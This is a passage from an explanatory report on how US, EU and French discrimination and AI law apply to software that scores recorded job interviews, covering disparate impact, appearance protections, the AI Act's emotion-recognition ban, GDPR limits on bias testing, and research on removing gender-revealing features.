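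An employer who learns of the deduction and keeps using the scorer is more exposed to a claim of intentional discrimination, though knowledge alone may not prove intent. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished between acting because of an effect and acting in spite of it. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent, so it is usually the more promising way of challenging scoring software.

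### The order of proof

Suppose 300 white and 200 Black candidates record interviews, and 90 of the white candidates (30%) and 36 of the Black candidates (18%) pass. A disparate-impact case over this difference has up to three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

The candidates must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Here the gap is about three standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large about once in 400 times. Candidates normally have to identify which part of the hiring process is responsible, but Title VII lets them challenge several parts together if those parts cannot be separated for analysis. When a neural network combines thousands of features, the candidates can therefore challenge the score as a whole.

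The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, recognise three kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related evidence shows that scores predict important elements of work behaviour.
- Content evidence shows that the test represents important parts of the job.
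- Construct evidence shows that the test measures characteristics that matter for doing the job well.

A vendor that has only compared its scores with raters' marks has a weak defence under these guidelines, because agreement with raters doesn't show that the scores predict how well people do the job.

If the employer succeeds, the candidates can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that meets its needs with less disparity. The obvious alternative is to score only the words. In Booth and colleagues' mock interviews, adding voice and picture to the words raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.45 to 0.46. The candidates would also have to show that scoring only the words narrows the racial gap, and they would probably need the employer's recordings to do so.

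### The four-fifths rule is not a safe harbour

In the example, the adverse impact ratio is 0.18/0.30, or 0.60, which is below the 0.8 threshold in the Uniform Guidelines. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences in selection rates can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers of applicants.

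If an employer scores 5,000 people from each of two groups and passes 50% of one and 42% of the other, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the gap is about eight standard deviations, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), a federal appeals court allowed Black police officers to rely on statistically significant differences in drug test results, even though more than 98% of Black officers had passed and the results easily satisfied the four-fifths rule.

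Headscarves present the opposite problem. Suppose only one of 12 candidates wearing headscarves passes, compared with 30% of everyone else. The ratio of pass rates is 0.28, but if each of the 12 had a 30% chance, one or none would pass about 8.5% of the time. A court might find this statistical evidence too weak. A counterfactual test on the 12 recordings could show that the scarf lowered every score, which would be much better evidence of the cause.

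An employer also cannot excuse a biased screening step by balancing the outcomes later. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), Black employees passed a written test at about 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion figures were no defence to claims by those the test had excluded. By the same reasoning, a candidate rejected by the scorer could sue even if the employer's final hires were balanced.

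### Facial difference, weight and age

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects people with a disability and people whom an employer regards as having an impairment. Its regulations list cosmetic disfigurement as a physical impairment. Since 2008, people rejected because of an impairment that is neither minor nor short-lived have not had to show that it limits their daily life. A person with a large facial scar can therefore be protected even if the scar doesn't limit what they can do.

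The ADA also forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The word "individual" matters because useful group statistics rarely exist for people with facial differences, who are few and whose conditions vary. A candidate with a disability may also ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as an interview with a person, but is unlikely to ask unless told that software scores the picture.

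Two recent complaints address other issues. The complaint against Intuit and HireVue concerns speech and captions, and a 2026 complaint about Emotify, a test sold by Criteria, concerns how well candidates read other people's faces.

Weight has much less protection. Federal appeals courts for the Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Circuits, which cover much of the Midwest and some neighbouring states, have held that obesity is an impairment under the ADA only if a physiological disorder causes it. But Washington State's Supreme Court held in 2019 that obesity is always an impairment under state law.

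A weight penalty can still be sex discrimination if it applies only to women. In Phillips v. Martin Marietta (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't refuse to hire mothers of young children while hiring fathers in the same position. The same reasoning would cover a scorer that marks down overweight women but not overweight men. An analysis of weight alone could miss that pattern.

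No federal statute specifically protects people from discrimination for being plain-looking. An applicant who receives a lower score because of their looks needs to connect it with a protected characteristic, for instance by showing that the scorer marks down plain-looking women but not plain-looking men. In Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989), the Supreme Court treated advice that a woman should dress and walk more femininely as evidence of sex discrimination.

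An appearance effect can also be linked to age, since a scorer may treat young faces as attractive. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over and allows disparate-impact claims. Employers can defend themselves more easily than under Title VII, because they need only prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that outside job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the act.

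The workers who compared First Impressions clips tended to favour the younger of two women but the older of two men. A scorer that learned this pattern could disadvantage older women while showing little overall gap between older and younger people. In Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming (2020), the Tenth Circuit allowed women over 40 to sue under Title VII for discrimination based on sex and age combined.

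### Places that protect appearance itself

Some states and cities have filled part of the gap.

| Place | What the law covers |
|---|---|
| Michigan | Height and weight |
| District of Columbia | Personal appearance, including bodily characteristics, dress and grooming |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Physical appearance |
| Santa Cruz, California | Height, weight and physical characteristics |
| San Francisco | Height and weight |
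| New York City | Height and weight, since November 2023 |
| California and more than 20 other states | Hair texture and styles associated with race, such as braids and locs |

The plain-looking candidate therefore has a much better claim in Washington, D.C., than in most of the country. Employers there may set appearance standards for a reasonable business purpose if they apply them uniformly, but a hidden deduction for an unattractive face is hard to describe as a standard that anyone set.

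State laws against hair discrimination address a weakness in Title VII. In EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions (2016), the Eleventh Circuit held that an employer could refuse to hire a Black woman who wouldn't cut off her dreadlocks, because a hairstyle, unlike race, can be changed. A scorer that marks down dreadlocks would raise the same issue under Title VII, but in a state with a hair law the candidate wouldn't need to persuade a court that discrimination based on a hairstyle is racial discrimination.

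### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact, the doctrine that best fits unintended software effects. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since stopped pursuing such claims, National Law Review reports in *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). On 4 June 2026 the EEOC adopted a national plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination.

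Five days later the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. It argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. In its view, if employers can be liable for statistical gaps alone, they will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits, and the government may not pressure them into discrimination it couldn't practise itself.

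Its main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit.

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose practices that are probably intentional discrimination. It proposes three limits:

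- An employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff must identify an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost, and causes less disparity.

Under the first limit, a case against the hypothetical scorer would depend on how the court described the practice. The employer would defend it as scoring interviews, which is a rational way to sort applicants, while the candidates would attack it as deducting points for darker skin, which is not a rational way to sort them.

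The second limit would make counterfactual tests more valuable because they isolate a cause. But the third could defeat the proposal to score only words, because the Office of Legal Counsel would side with the employer whenever an alternative's effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", and an employer could debate the difference between 0.45 and 0.46.

The third limit is the hardest to reconcile with Title VII. Under the statute, candidates can win at the second step if the employer fails to justify the practice, and they need to show an alternative only if the employer succeeds. The Office of Legal Counsel describes the steps in that order, but then makes an alternative a condition of any liability. It defends this by arguing that courts should choose a reading that avoids constitutional problems where the text reasonably allows one.

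In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), the National Women's Law Center objects that only Congress and the courts can change the law. It also points out that the Office relies on Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), part of which Congress rejected in 1991 by making employers prove their business justification. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of former EEOC leaders called the Office's opinion "legally flawed".

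Law firms disagree about which federal agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green, in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, describes it as binding only the EEOC, while *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026), in National Law Review, says it binds all of them. Both accept that it isn't a court ruling. The opinion doesn't cover age claims, because the Constitution treats age differently from race.

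Private plaintiffs can therefore still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC and can sue once the agency issues a right-to-sue notice. But they lose the agency's help. An EEOC investigator can demand a vendor's validation records before anyone goes to court. Without that help, a rejected candidate must usually pay a lawyer and persuade a judge to let the case proceed before seeing those records.

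Employers will probably use the Justice Department's arguments in these cases, according to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government) reports that legal scholars see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* would not by itself end disparate impact doctrine, because Congress has written it into the statute. The Court would have to reinterpret that provision or strike it down.

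The federal four-fifths rule may also disappear. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management had already removed references to the guidelines from federal personnel regulations on 31 July, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports. Courts could still consider the four-fifths ratio as evidence, since they never treated the guidelines as binding law.

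In December 2025, by contrast, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules, and New York wrote the disparate-impact standard into its Human Rights Law. Candidates in those states can bring a disparate-impact claim that doesn't depend on Title VII.

### Correcting scores by race or sex

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to race norming, in which the federal employment service compared job seekers' results on an aptitude test only with those of people from the same racial group. The ban has no exception for an adjustment that cancels a known error, so a developer who discovers that the scorer marks candidates down for darker skin can't correct this by adding 0.3 points to every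 darker-skinned candidate's score.

It is less clear whether the ban covers fairness-aware training, in which the developer uses candidates' race or sex during training to find weights that produce smaller gaps between groups. The finished scorer applies the same formula to everyone and does not take race or sex as an input.

Pauline Kim, a law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that taking race into account when building a model isn't necessarily discrimination. On this view, training a model creates a test rather than altering the results of one. Test designers have long chosen between equally useful questions by considering their effects on different groups. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

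The opposing argument starts with the breadth of the phrase "otherwise alter the results". Suppose the cut-off is 3.50, and a candidate would score 3.52 with the original weights but 3.47 with the new ones. If the developer changed the weights to improve another group's pass rate, the candidate can say he lost the interview because of race. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a similar view of discrimination in general, arguing that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance.

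The ban's wording covers changes to individual scores and cut-offs more clearly than it covers training, but the reason for retraining is still likely to matter. A developer who can show that the original score penalised dim pictures is correcting a measurement error, and the candidate with 3.52 had no right to benefit from that error. Repeatedly changing the weights until two groups pass at equal rates is harder to defend. Rescoring people who have already received results also looks much more like Ricci than retraining before the next round does.

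The risk has grown since June 2026. On 29 June, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines to defend later actions. Husch Blackwell notes that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary plans still stand. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, expects the EEOC to sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims.

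None of this prevents a developer from training a scorer to ignore glasses, bookshelves or lighting. This training needs no information about race or sex, so the ban on score adjustment doesn't apply, even if one group benefits more than another.

### When a vendor supplies the score

Employers remain responsible for their hiring decisions when they buy the scorer from a vendor. Mobley v. Workday, a federal case in California, concerns whether the vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. The software screens written applications, not video.

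In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Title VII's definition of an employer includes its agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join.

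These rulings didn't decide whether Workday's software discriminates. The agency theory would apply more readily to a video vendor whose software rejects candidates automatically than to one that only shows recruiters a score. The theory matters to candidates because one vendor may score applicants for hundreds of employers, and the vendor holds most of the evidence about how the scorer works.

### State rules on automated interviews

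Illinois has regulated this technology directly since 2020. Under its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, an employer that wants AI to analyse a recorded interview must tell the candidate beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get the candidate's consent. Candidates can have their recordings deleted within 30 days of asking. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of the video to choose whom to meet in person must also report the race and ethnicity of those it selects and rejects.

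The act would let a candidate learn that the scorer evaluates facial expressions, but it doesn't forbid the scorer from deducting points for plain looks. The reports on race and ethnicity wouldn't reveal that deduction either, and an employer can avoid the reporting duty by having a recruiter help make the selection. A broader amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring.

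Maryland's law is narrower. Since October 2020, it has required employers to get a signed waiver before using a facial recognition service to create a facial template during an interview. The law defines such a service as technology that analyses facial features to recognise or persistently track people, so software that only measures smiles might not be covered. HireVue drew a similar distinction when it denied using facial recognition, saying that it didn't identify anyone.

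California's Civil Rights Council addressed appearance more directly in regulations that took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems, including software that analyses facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews. Under the regulations, analysing facial expressions or other physical characteristics may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability, and an employer may need to offer an accommodation. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, and a rejected candidate's lawyer could examine it. The regulations also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim.

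New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates how often each sex and each racial or ethnic group scores above the median, then compares the rates. The auditor could miss the scorer's deductions for weight and plain looks, even though the city separately prohibits weight discrimination.

In 2024 Colorado passed a more demanding law, Senate Bill 24-205, which required developers and users of high-risk AI, including hiring systems, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers would have had to assess their systems' effects and give rejected candidates reasons and a chance to appeal, with human review where feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, giving itself another session to amend it. That December President Trump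 criticised the law in an executive order that also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect what Colorado employers must do now.

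## European law: banned inferences, high-risk systems and sensitive data

The European Union regulates both scoring software itself and the discrimination that can result from it. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others, including most hiring software. Separate equality directives forbid employers to discriminate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of personal data, including the data vendors need to test for ethnic bias.

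### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include hiring, even though candidates don't yet work for the employer. Its February 2025 guidelines give emotion recognition during recruitment as an example of a banned practice, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban covers both vendors of such software and employers who use it. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines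 on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that authoritative interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act's preamble lists examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, embarrassment, excitement and contempt. Pain and fatigue don't count, because they are physical states. Detecting an expression such as a smile doesn't count as recognising an emotion unless the software also concludes that the person is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. HireVue once used facial movements to judge how excited a candidate seemed, which the ban would now cover.

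The software must also draw its conclusion from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a facial image or voice recording. The table shows how these conditions apply to software that scores interviews.

| What the software does | Does the emotion ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Infers from the face that a candidate is excited | Yes |
| Infers from the transcript that a candidate is excited | No, because written words aren't biometric data |
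| Counts smiles and reports the number | No |
| Infers from the face that a candidate intends to leave within a year | Disputed |
| Estimates conscientiousness from the face | Probably not |
| Turns facial movements directly into a hireability score | Unclear |

The dispute over intentions arises because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban, but notes that the Dutch data protection authority takes the opposite view.

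Personality traits are in neither list. Conscientiousness is lasting, while an emotion is passing, so software could estimate traits without inferring an emotion. Retorio's software, for example, rated a man as more conscientious when a bookshelf appeared behind him. If a model gives higher scores to candidates who smile more, the ban probably applies when the vendor calls the score "enthusiasm", but probably not when the vendor calls it "extraversion". The Commission's guidelines treat an attitude such as enthusiasm as an emotion to stop vendors from evading the ban by changing the label.

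A hireability score is harder to classify, because a neural network may compute something close to "looks happy" as an intermediate step, even if no one designed it to. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function. A regulator could argue that it should, since the reasons for the ban, such as poor reliability and differences between cultures, apply equally to hireability scores that depend on facial expressions. The vendor would reply that its software is not a system "to infer emotions", and that courts shouldn't broadly interpret a prohibition that carries such high fines.

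A vendor might also deny that it uses biometric data. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, which a count of smiles does not do. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission follows the Act's definition. But under the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, so a court might apply the GDPR's narrower definition.

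### Sorting people by race or religion

Article 5(1)(g) also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by their presumed race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. A vendor therefore can't sell software that uses candidates' faces to label them by race.

The ban doesn't cover the hypothetical scorer that deducts 0.3 points for darker skin, because that scorer produces a number, such as 3.2, and never assigns the candidate to a racial category. It also doesn't cover the deduction for headscarves, because a scarf isn't part of the body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, exclude scarves, hats and crosses from biometric categorisation.

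Sex, age and ethnic origin aren't on the list of banned inferences, though the draft guidelines treat software that infers ethnic origin as high-risk. A vendor probably couldn't reliably infer ethnic origin from a face without also inferring race, which is banned.

Researchers who want to check a scorer for racial bias may need to label faces by race. The ban makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which should cover a developer who labels training videos to see whether each group is well represented. The GDPR's restrictions on the labels still apply.

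### Duties on high-risk hiring systems

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The draft guidelines give the example of software that scores applicants' written or oral answers and ranks them for interview, and also mention systems that process video. A scorer that uses only the transcript, like HireVue's, is therefore high-risk too. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can avoid the classification, but not if it profiles people, as a personality scorer does.

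High-risk systems remain legal if the vendor and the employer meet certain duties.

| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Data quality | The vendor must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. It must also state what it assumes the data measure. |
| Bias checks | The vendor must look for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. |
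| Human oversight | The vendor must design the system so that a person can understand its limits and override it. The employer must give this job to someone competent. |
| Records | The vendor must keep technical documentation for ten years. The employer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. |
| Information | The employer must tell candidates that it is using the system. |

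The duty to state what the data measure is directly relevant to construct contamination. For example, a vendor that trained its scorer on the First Impressions dataset would have to explain why strangers' choices between YouTube clips measure suitability for a job.

The bias checks are less certain to uncover a penalty for glasses or plain looks, because EU equality law protects neither. A vendor could argue that it only has to look for discrimination on the grounds that law lists, such as sex and ethnicity. The counterargument is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, which include social origin and property. On that reading, the vendor might also have to check whether candidates score higher for sitting in a well-furnished room.

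Human oversight won't necessarily catch these effects either. A recruiter who sees a score of 3.2 can't tell that the same answer would have scored 3.5 if the candidate hadn't worn a headscarf. The recruiter would need the results of a counterfactual test, which the Act doesn't specifically require.

In the EU, vendors of hiring systems assess their own compliance, while New York City requires an independent auditor, though for a much narrower test. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is far shorter than the four years California employers must keep their data. A European candidate who complains late may therefore find that the employer has deleted the logs.

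### When the duties start

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and the other uses on that list. The main reason was that the technical standards meant to help vendors comply were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates.

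Systems put on the market before that date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. If one vendor launches a scorer in November 2027 and another launches an identical one in January 2028, only the later scorer has to comply, and the first vendor can keep selling the old design to new customers. It's unclear whether retraining a model on new ratings counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The bans apply to older systems too.

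In the meantime, the GDPR gives candidates some protection by restricting decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's hireability score could be an automated decision if the employer rejects nearly everyone below the cut-off, even when a recruiter formally confirms each rejection.

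### Direct and indirect discrimination

Three directives, which member states have written into national law, together prohibit discrimination in access to employment based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of one of these grounds. Unlike disparate treatment in American law, it doesn't require intent. Suppose a counterfactual test lightens a candidate's skin and changes nothing else, and the score rises from 3.2 to 3.5. The candidate has a strong argument that the employer discriminated directly, even though neither the employer nor the vendor chose to lower the score for darker skin. The employer's only defences are narrow exceptions, chiefly for a genuine requirement of the job, and office work doesn't require a particular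 skin colour.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful if the employer has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Suppose the scorer doesn't respond to skin colour itself, but marks down dim recordings, and darker-skinned candidates more often appear dim on camera. Lighting is a neutral criterion, so the employer can try to justify the result:

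- The aim, choosing suitable staff from a large field, is legitimate.
- Scoring interviews is an appropriate means only if the scores help to identify suitable staff. Agreement with raters is weak evidence of that.
- Using the picture is necessary only if nothing less harmful would serve the aim as well.

The last step would be difficult for many vendors, because voice and picture added almost nothing to the words in Booth and colleagues' mock interviews. In Europe, the employer has to show that the picture was necessary, whereas in the United States candidates have to propose scoring by words alone as a better alternative.

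If candidates establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In Danfoss (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that employees couldn't understand, so the Court of Justice required the employer to prove that the system wasn't discriminatory. A court could treat an opaque scorer the same way. But candidates rarely know how others scored, and in Meister (2012) the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, although refusing to disclose any information can count against the employer.

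The Court has allowed some employers to ban all visible religious signs, including headscarves, under a genuine policy of neutrality. A scorer that marks down only headscarves doesn't apply such a policy. The employer also couldn't defend the scorer by arguing that the raters or its customers prefer uncovered hair. In Bougnaoui (2017), the Court held that a customer's wish not to deal with a woman in a headscarf isn't a genuine requirement of the job.

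In Kaltoft (2014), which concerned a Danish childminder, the Court held that EU law doesn't prohibit discrimination based on obesity as such. Obesity can amount to a disability if it causes a long-term limitation that hinders the person's working life. This test is difficult for someone whose facial scar has no physical effect on their work, because they would have to argue that other people's reactions are the barrier.

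### France and physical appearance

Article L1132-1 of the French labour code fills much of this gap. It prohibits excluding anyone from recruitment because of physical appearance, as well as on the grounds in the EU directives. The table compares the hypothetical scorer's five deductions.

| The scorer marks down | EU directives | French labour code |
|---|---|---|
| Headscarves | Religion | Religion, possibly appearance |
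| Darker skin | Racial or ethnic origin | Origin or appearance |
| Facial difference | Disability, if it hinders working life | Appearance |
| Higher weight | Disability, if it hinders working life | Appearance |
| Plain looks | None | Appearance |

A candidate in Paris who is treated worse for looking plain can therefore claim discrimination without showing a link to sex, age or disability. An employer can defend the difference in treatment if appearance is a genuine and decisive requirement of the job and the requirement is proportionate, as it might be for a film role.

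Accessories may also count as appearance. In 2012 France's Court of Cassation ruled that a restaurant had discriminated against a waiter by dismissing him for wearing earrings, because it objected to his appearance as a man. The ruling concerned both appearance and sex, so it doesn't settle whether penalizing men and women equally for wearing glasses would be unlawful, but the wording of the code could support that claim.

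The labour code also requires recruitment methods to be relevant to their purpose, and employers must tell candidates about them beforehand. A candidate could use the relevance requirement to challenge a scorer that gives higher marks when a bookshelf is visible, without showing that the bookshelf stands in for a protected characteristic.

### Why testing for ethnic bias is difficult

To check whether its scorer marks down candidates of North African origin, a vendor needs to know which candidates are of that origin so it can compare their scores with those of other candidates. But the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. This prohibition doesn't cover sex or age, so a vendor can test for gaps between men and women much more easily.

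Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, and candidates who want a job may feel unable to refuse. If they do feel free, many may decline. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are of North African origin, and 18% of them pass, compared with 30% of the rest. If all the candidates disclose their origin, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If only half of each group discloses it and the pass rates stay the same, the figure rises to nearly 8%, and the vendor may wrongly dismiss a real problem as chance.

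The restriction on sensitive data also covers origin guessed from names or faces. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive information from them. Wrong guesses can also hide a gap between groups.

The AI Act supplies another exception. The GDPR allows processing for a substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it, and the original Act let vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems. The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January that the exception remain limited to what is strictly necessary, as National Law Review reported, and the final text includes that limit. The vendor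 must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
- The vendor limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the vendor documents it.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The vendor deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
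- Its records explain why it needed the data and why others wouldn't do.

Vendors can use this permission now, although their duty to check for bias starts only in December 2027. Employers also have the permission, but no equivalent duty to check for bias.

Article 4a removes the main legal obstacle but leaves several practical ones. It doesn't oblige candidates to state their origin. A vendor must also explain why synthetic data, most obviously generated faces, wouldn't suffice. The vendor could argue that tests using generated faces are unreliable, since many of Mujtaba and Mahapatra's edits to African-American speakers' faces seem to have failed.

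The ban on sharing the data is more awkward, because the employer often knows the candidates while the vendor understands the model. An employer that collects data on ethnicity apparently can't pass it to the vendor. The employer can ask for the scores and compare them itself, but then the vendor, which is best able to find the cause of any gap, never sees the data. An outside auditor faces the same problem, unless a court decides that someone working on the vendor's instructions isn't another party. Because of the deletion rule, a vendor may also have to collect the data again if it retrains its scorer a year later. Training methods designed to work without group data would avoid some of these difficulties.

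In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race. An EU regulation takes precedence over ordinary national law, but it is uncertain how a French court would reconcile Article 4a with that ruling. A cautious vendor might instead compare candidates by where they or their parents were born. A Black candidate born in Paris to French-born parents would then be in the same group as a white candidate with the same background, even if the scorer gave them different marks because of their skin color.

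## Removing the features that reveal gender

Booth and colleagues tried two ways to reduce gender bias in models trained on mock interviews. One rescaled every feature separately for men and women, and the other deleted the features that best predicted gender. Neither clearly improved on a model that scored interviews from the words alone.

### Rescaling and deletion

The team tried the corrections on the 262 men and 262 women it had matched on hireability ratings. The six non-binary participants were too few to analyse. The team ran 100 trials of each model for the words, the voice, the picture and all three together, splitting the same 524 people differently each time.

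Rescaling replaces each value with its distance from the average for the candidate's own gender:

*rescaled value* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the original value, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation for that gender. Suppose men's voices average 120 hertz and women's 200, each with a standard deviation of 20. A man at 130 hertz and a woman at 210 both get 0.5, so pitch no longer separates them. But the method requires the employer to know each candidate's gender, and it is unclear which average would apply to a non-binary candidate. American law also bans adjusting test scores by sex. Booth and colleagues tried the method for research and advise against using it.

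Developers who use deletion need information about gender only while building the model. The team trained a random forest to predict gender, removed the ten features it relied on most, and repeated the process with the remaining features until none were left. They then chose the feature set whose AUROC for predicting gender was closest to 0.5, the value expected from random guessing, and trained the hireability model on it.

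Each cell below gives the average for the original model, the rescaled model and the model after deletion, in that order. The adverse impact ratio is for an employer that selects the top tenth of candidates.

| Inputs | Rank correlation with human ratings | Gender predictability (AUROC) | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 / 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.73 / 0.99 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.85 |
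| Voice | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.99 / 0.69 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Picture | 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.79 / 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.60 / 0.80 |
| All three | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.81 / 0.87 |

Rescaling hid much of the gender information in the voice and picture, but it made gender almost perfectly predictable from the words, raising the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.99. Booth and colleagues point to known differences in how men and women use language, but those differences existed before rescaling, so they can't explain the increase.

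The likely cause is that most people never say most words. Suppose the measure for "support" averages 0.2 among men, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 0.3 among women, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Anyone who never says "support" has a value of 0, which rescaling changes to −0.5 for a man and −0.6 for a woman, so every unused word now reveals the candidate's gender. The selection ratio hardly changed, probably because the raters had given both groups the same average rating and using gender would have done little to improve the hireability model's predictions.

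### What deletion left behind

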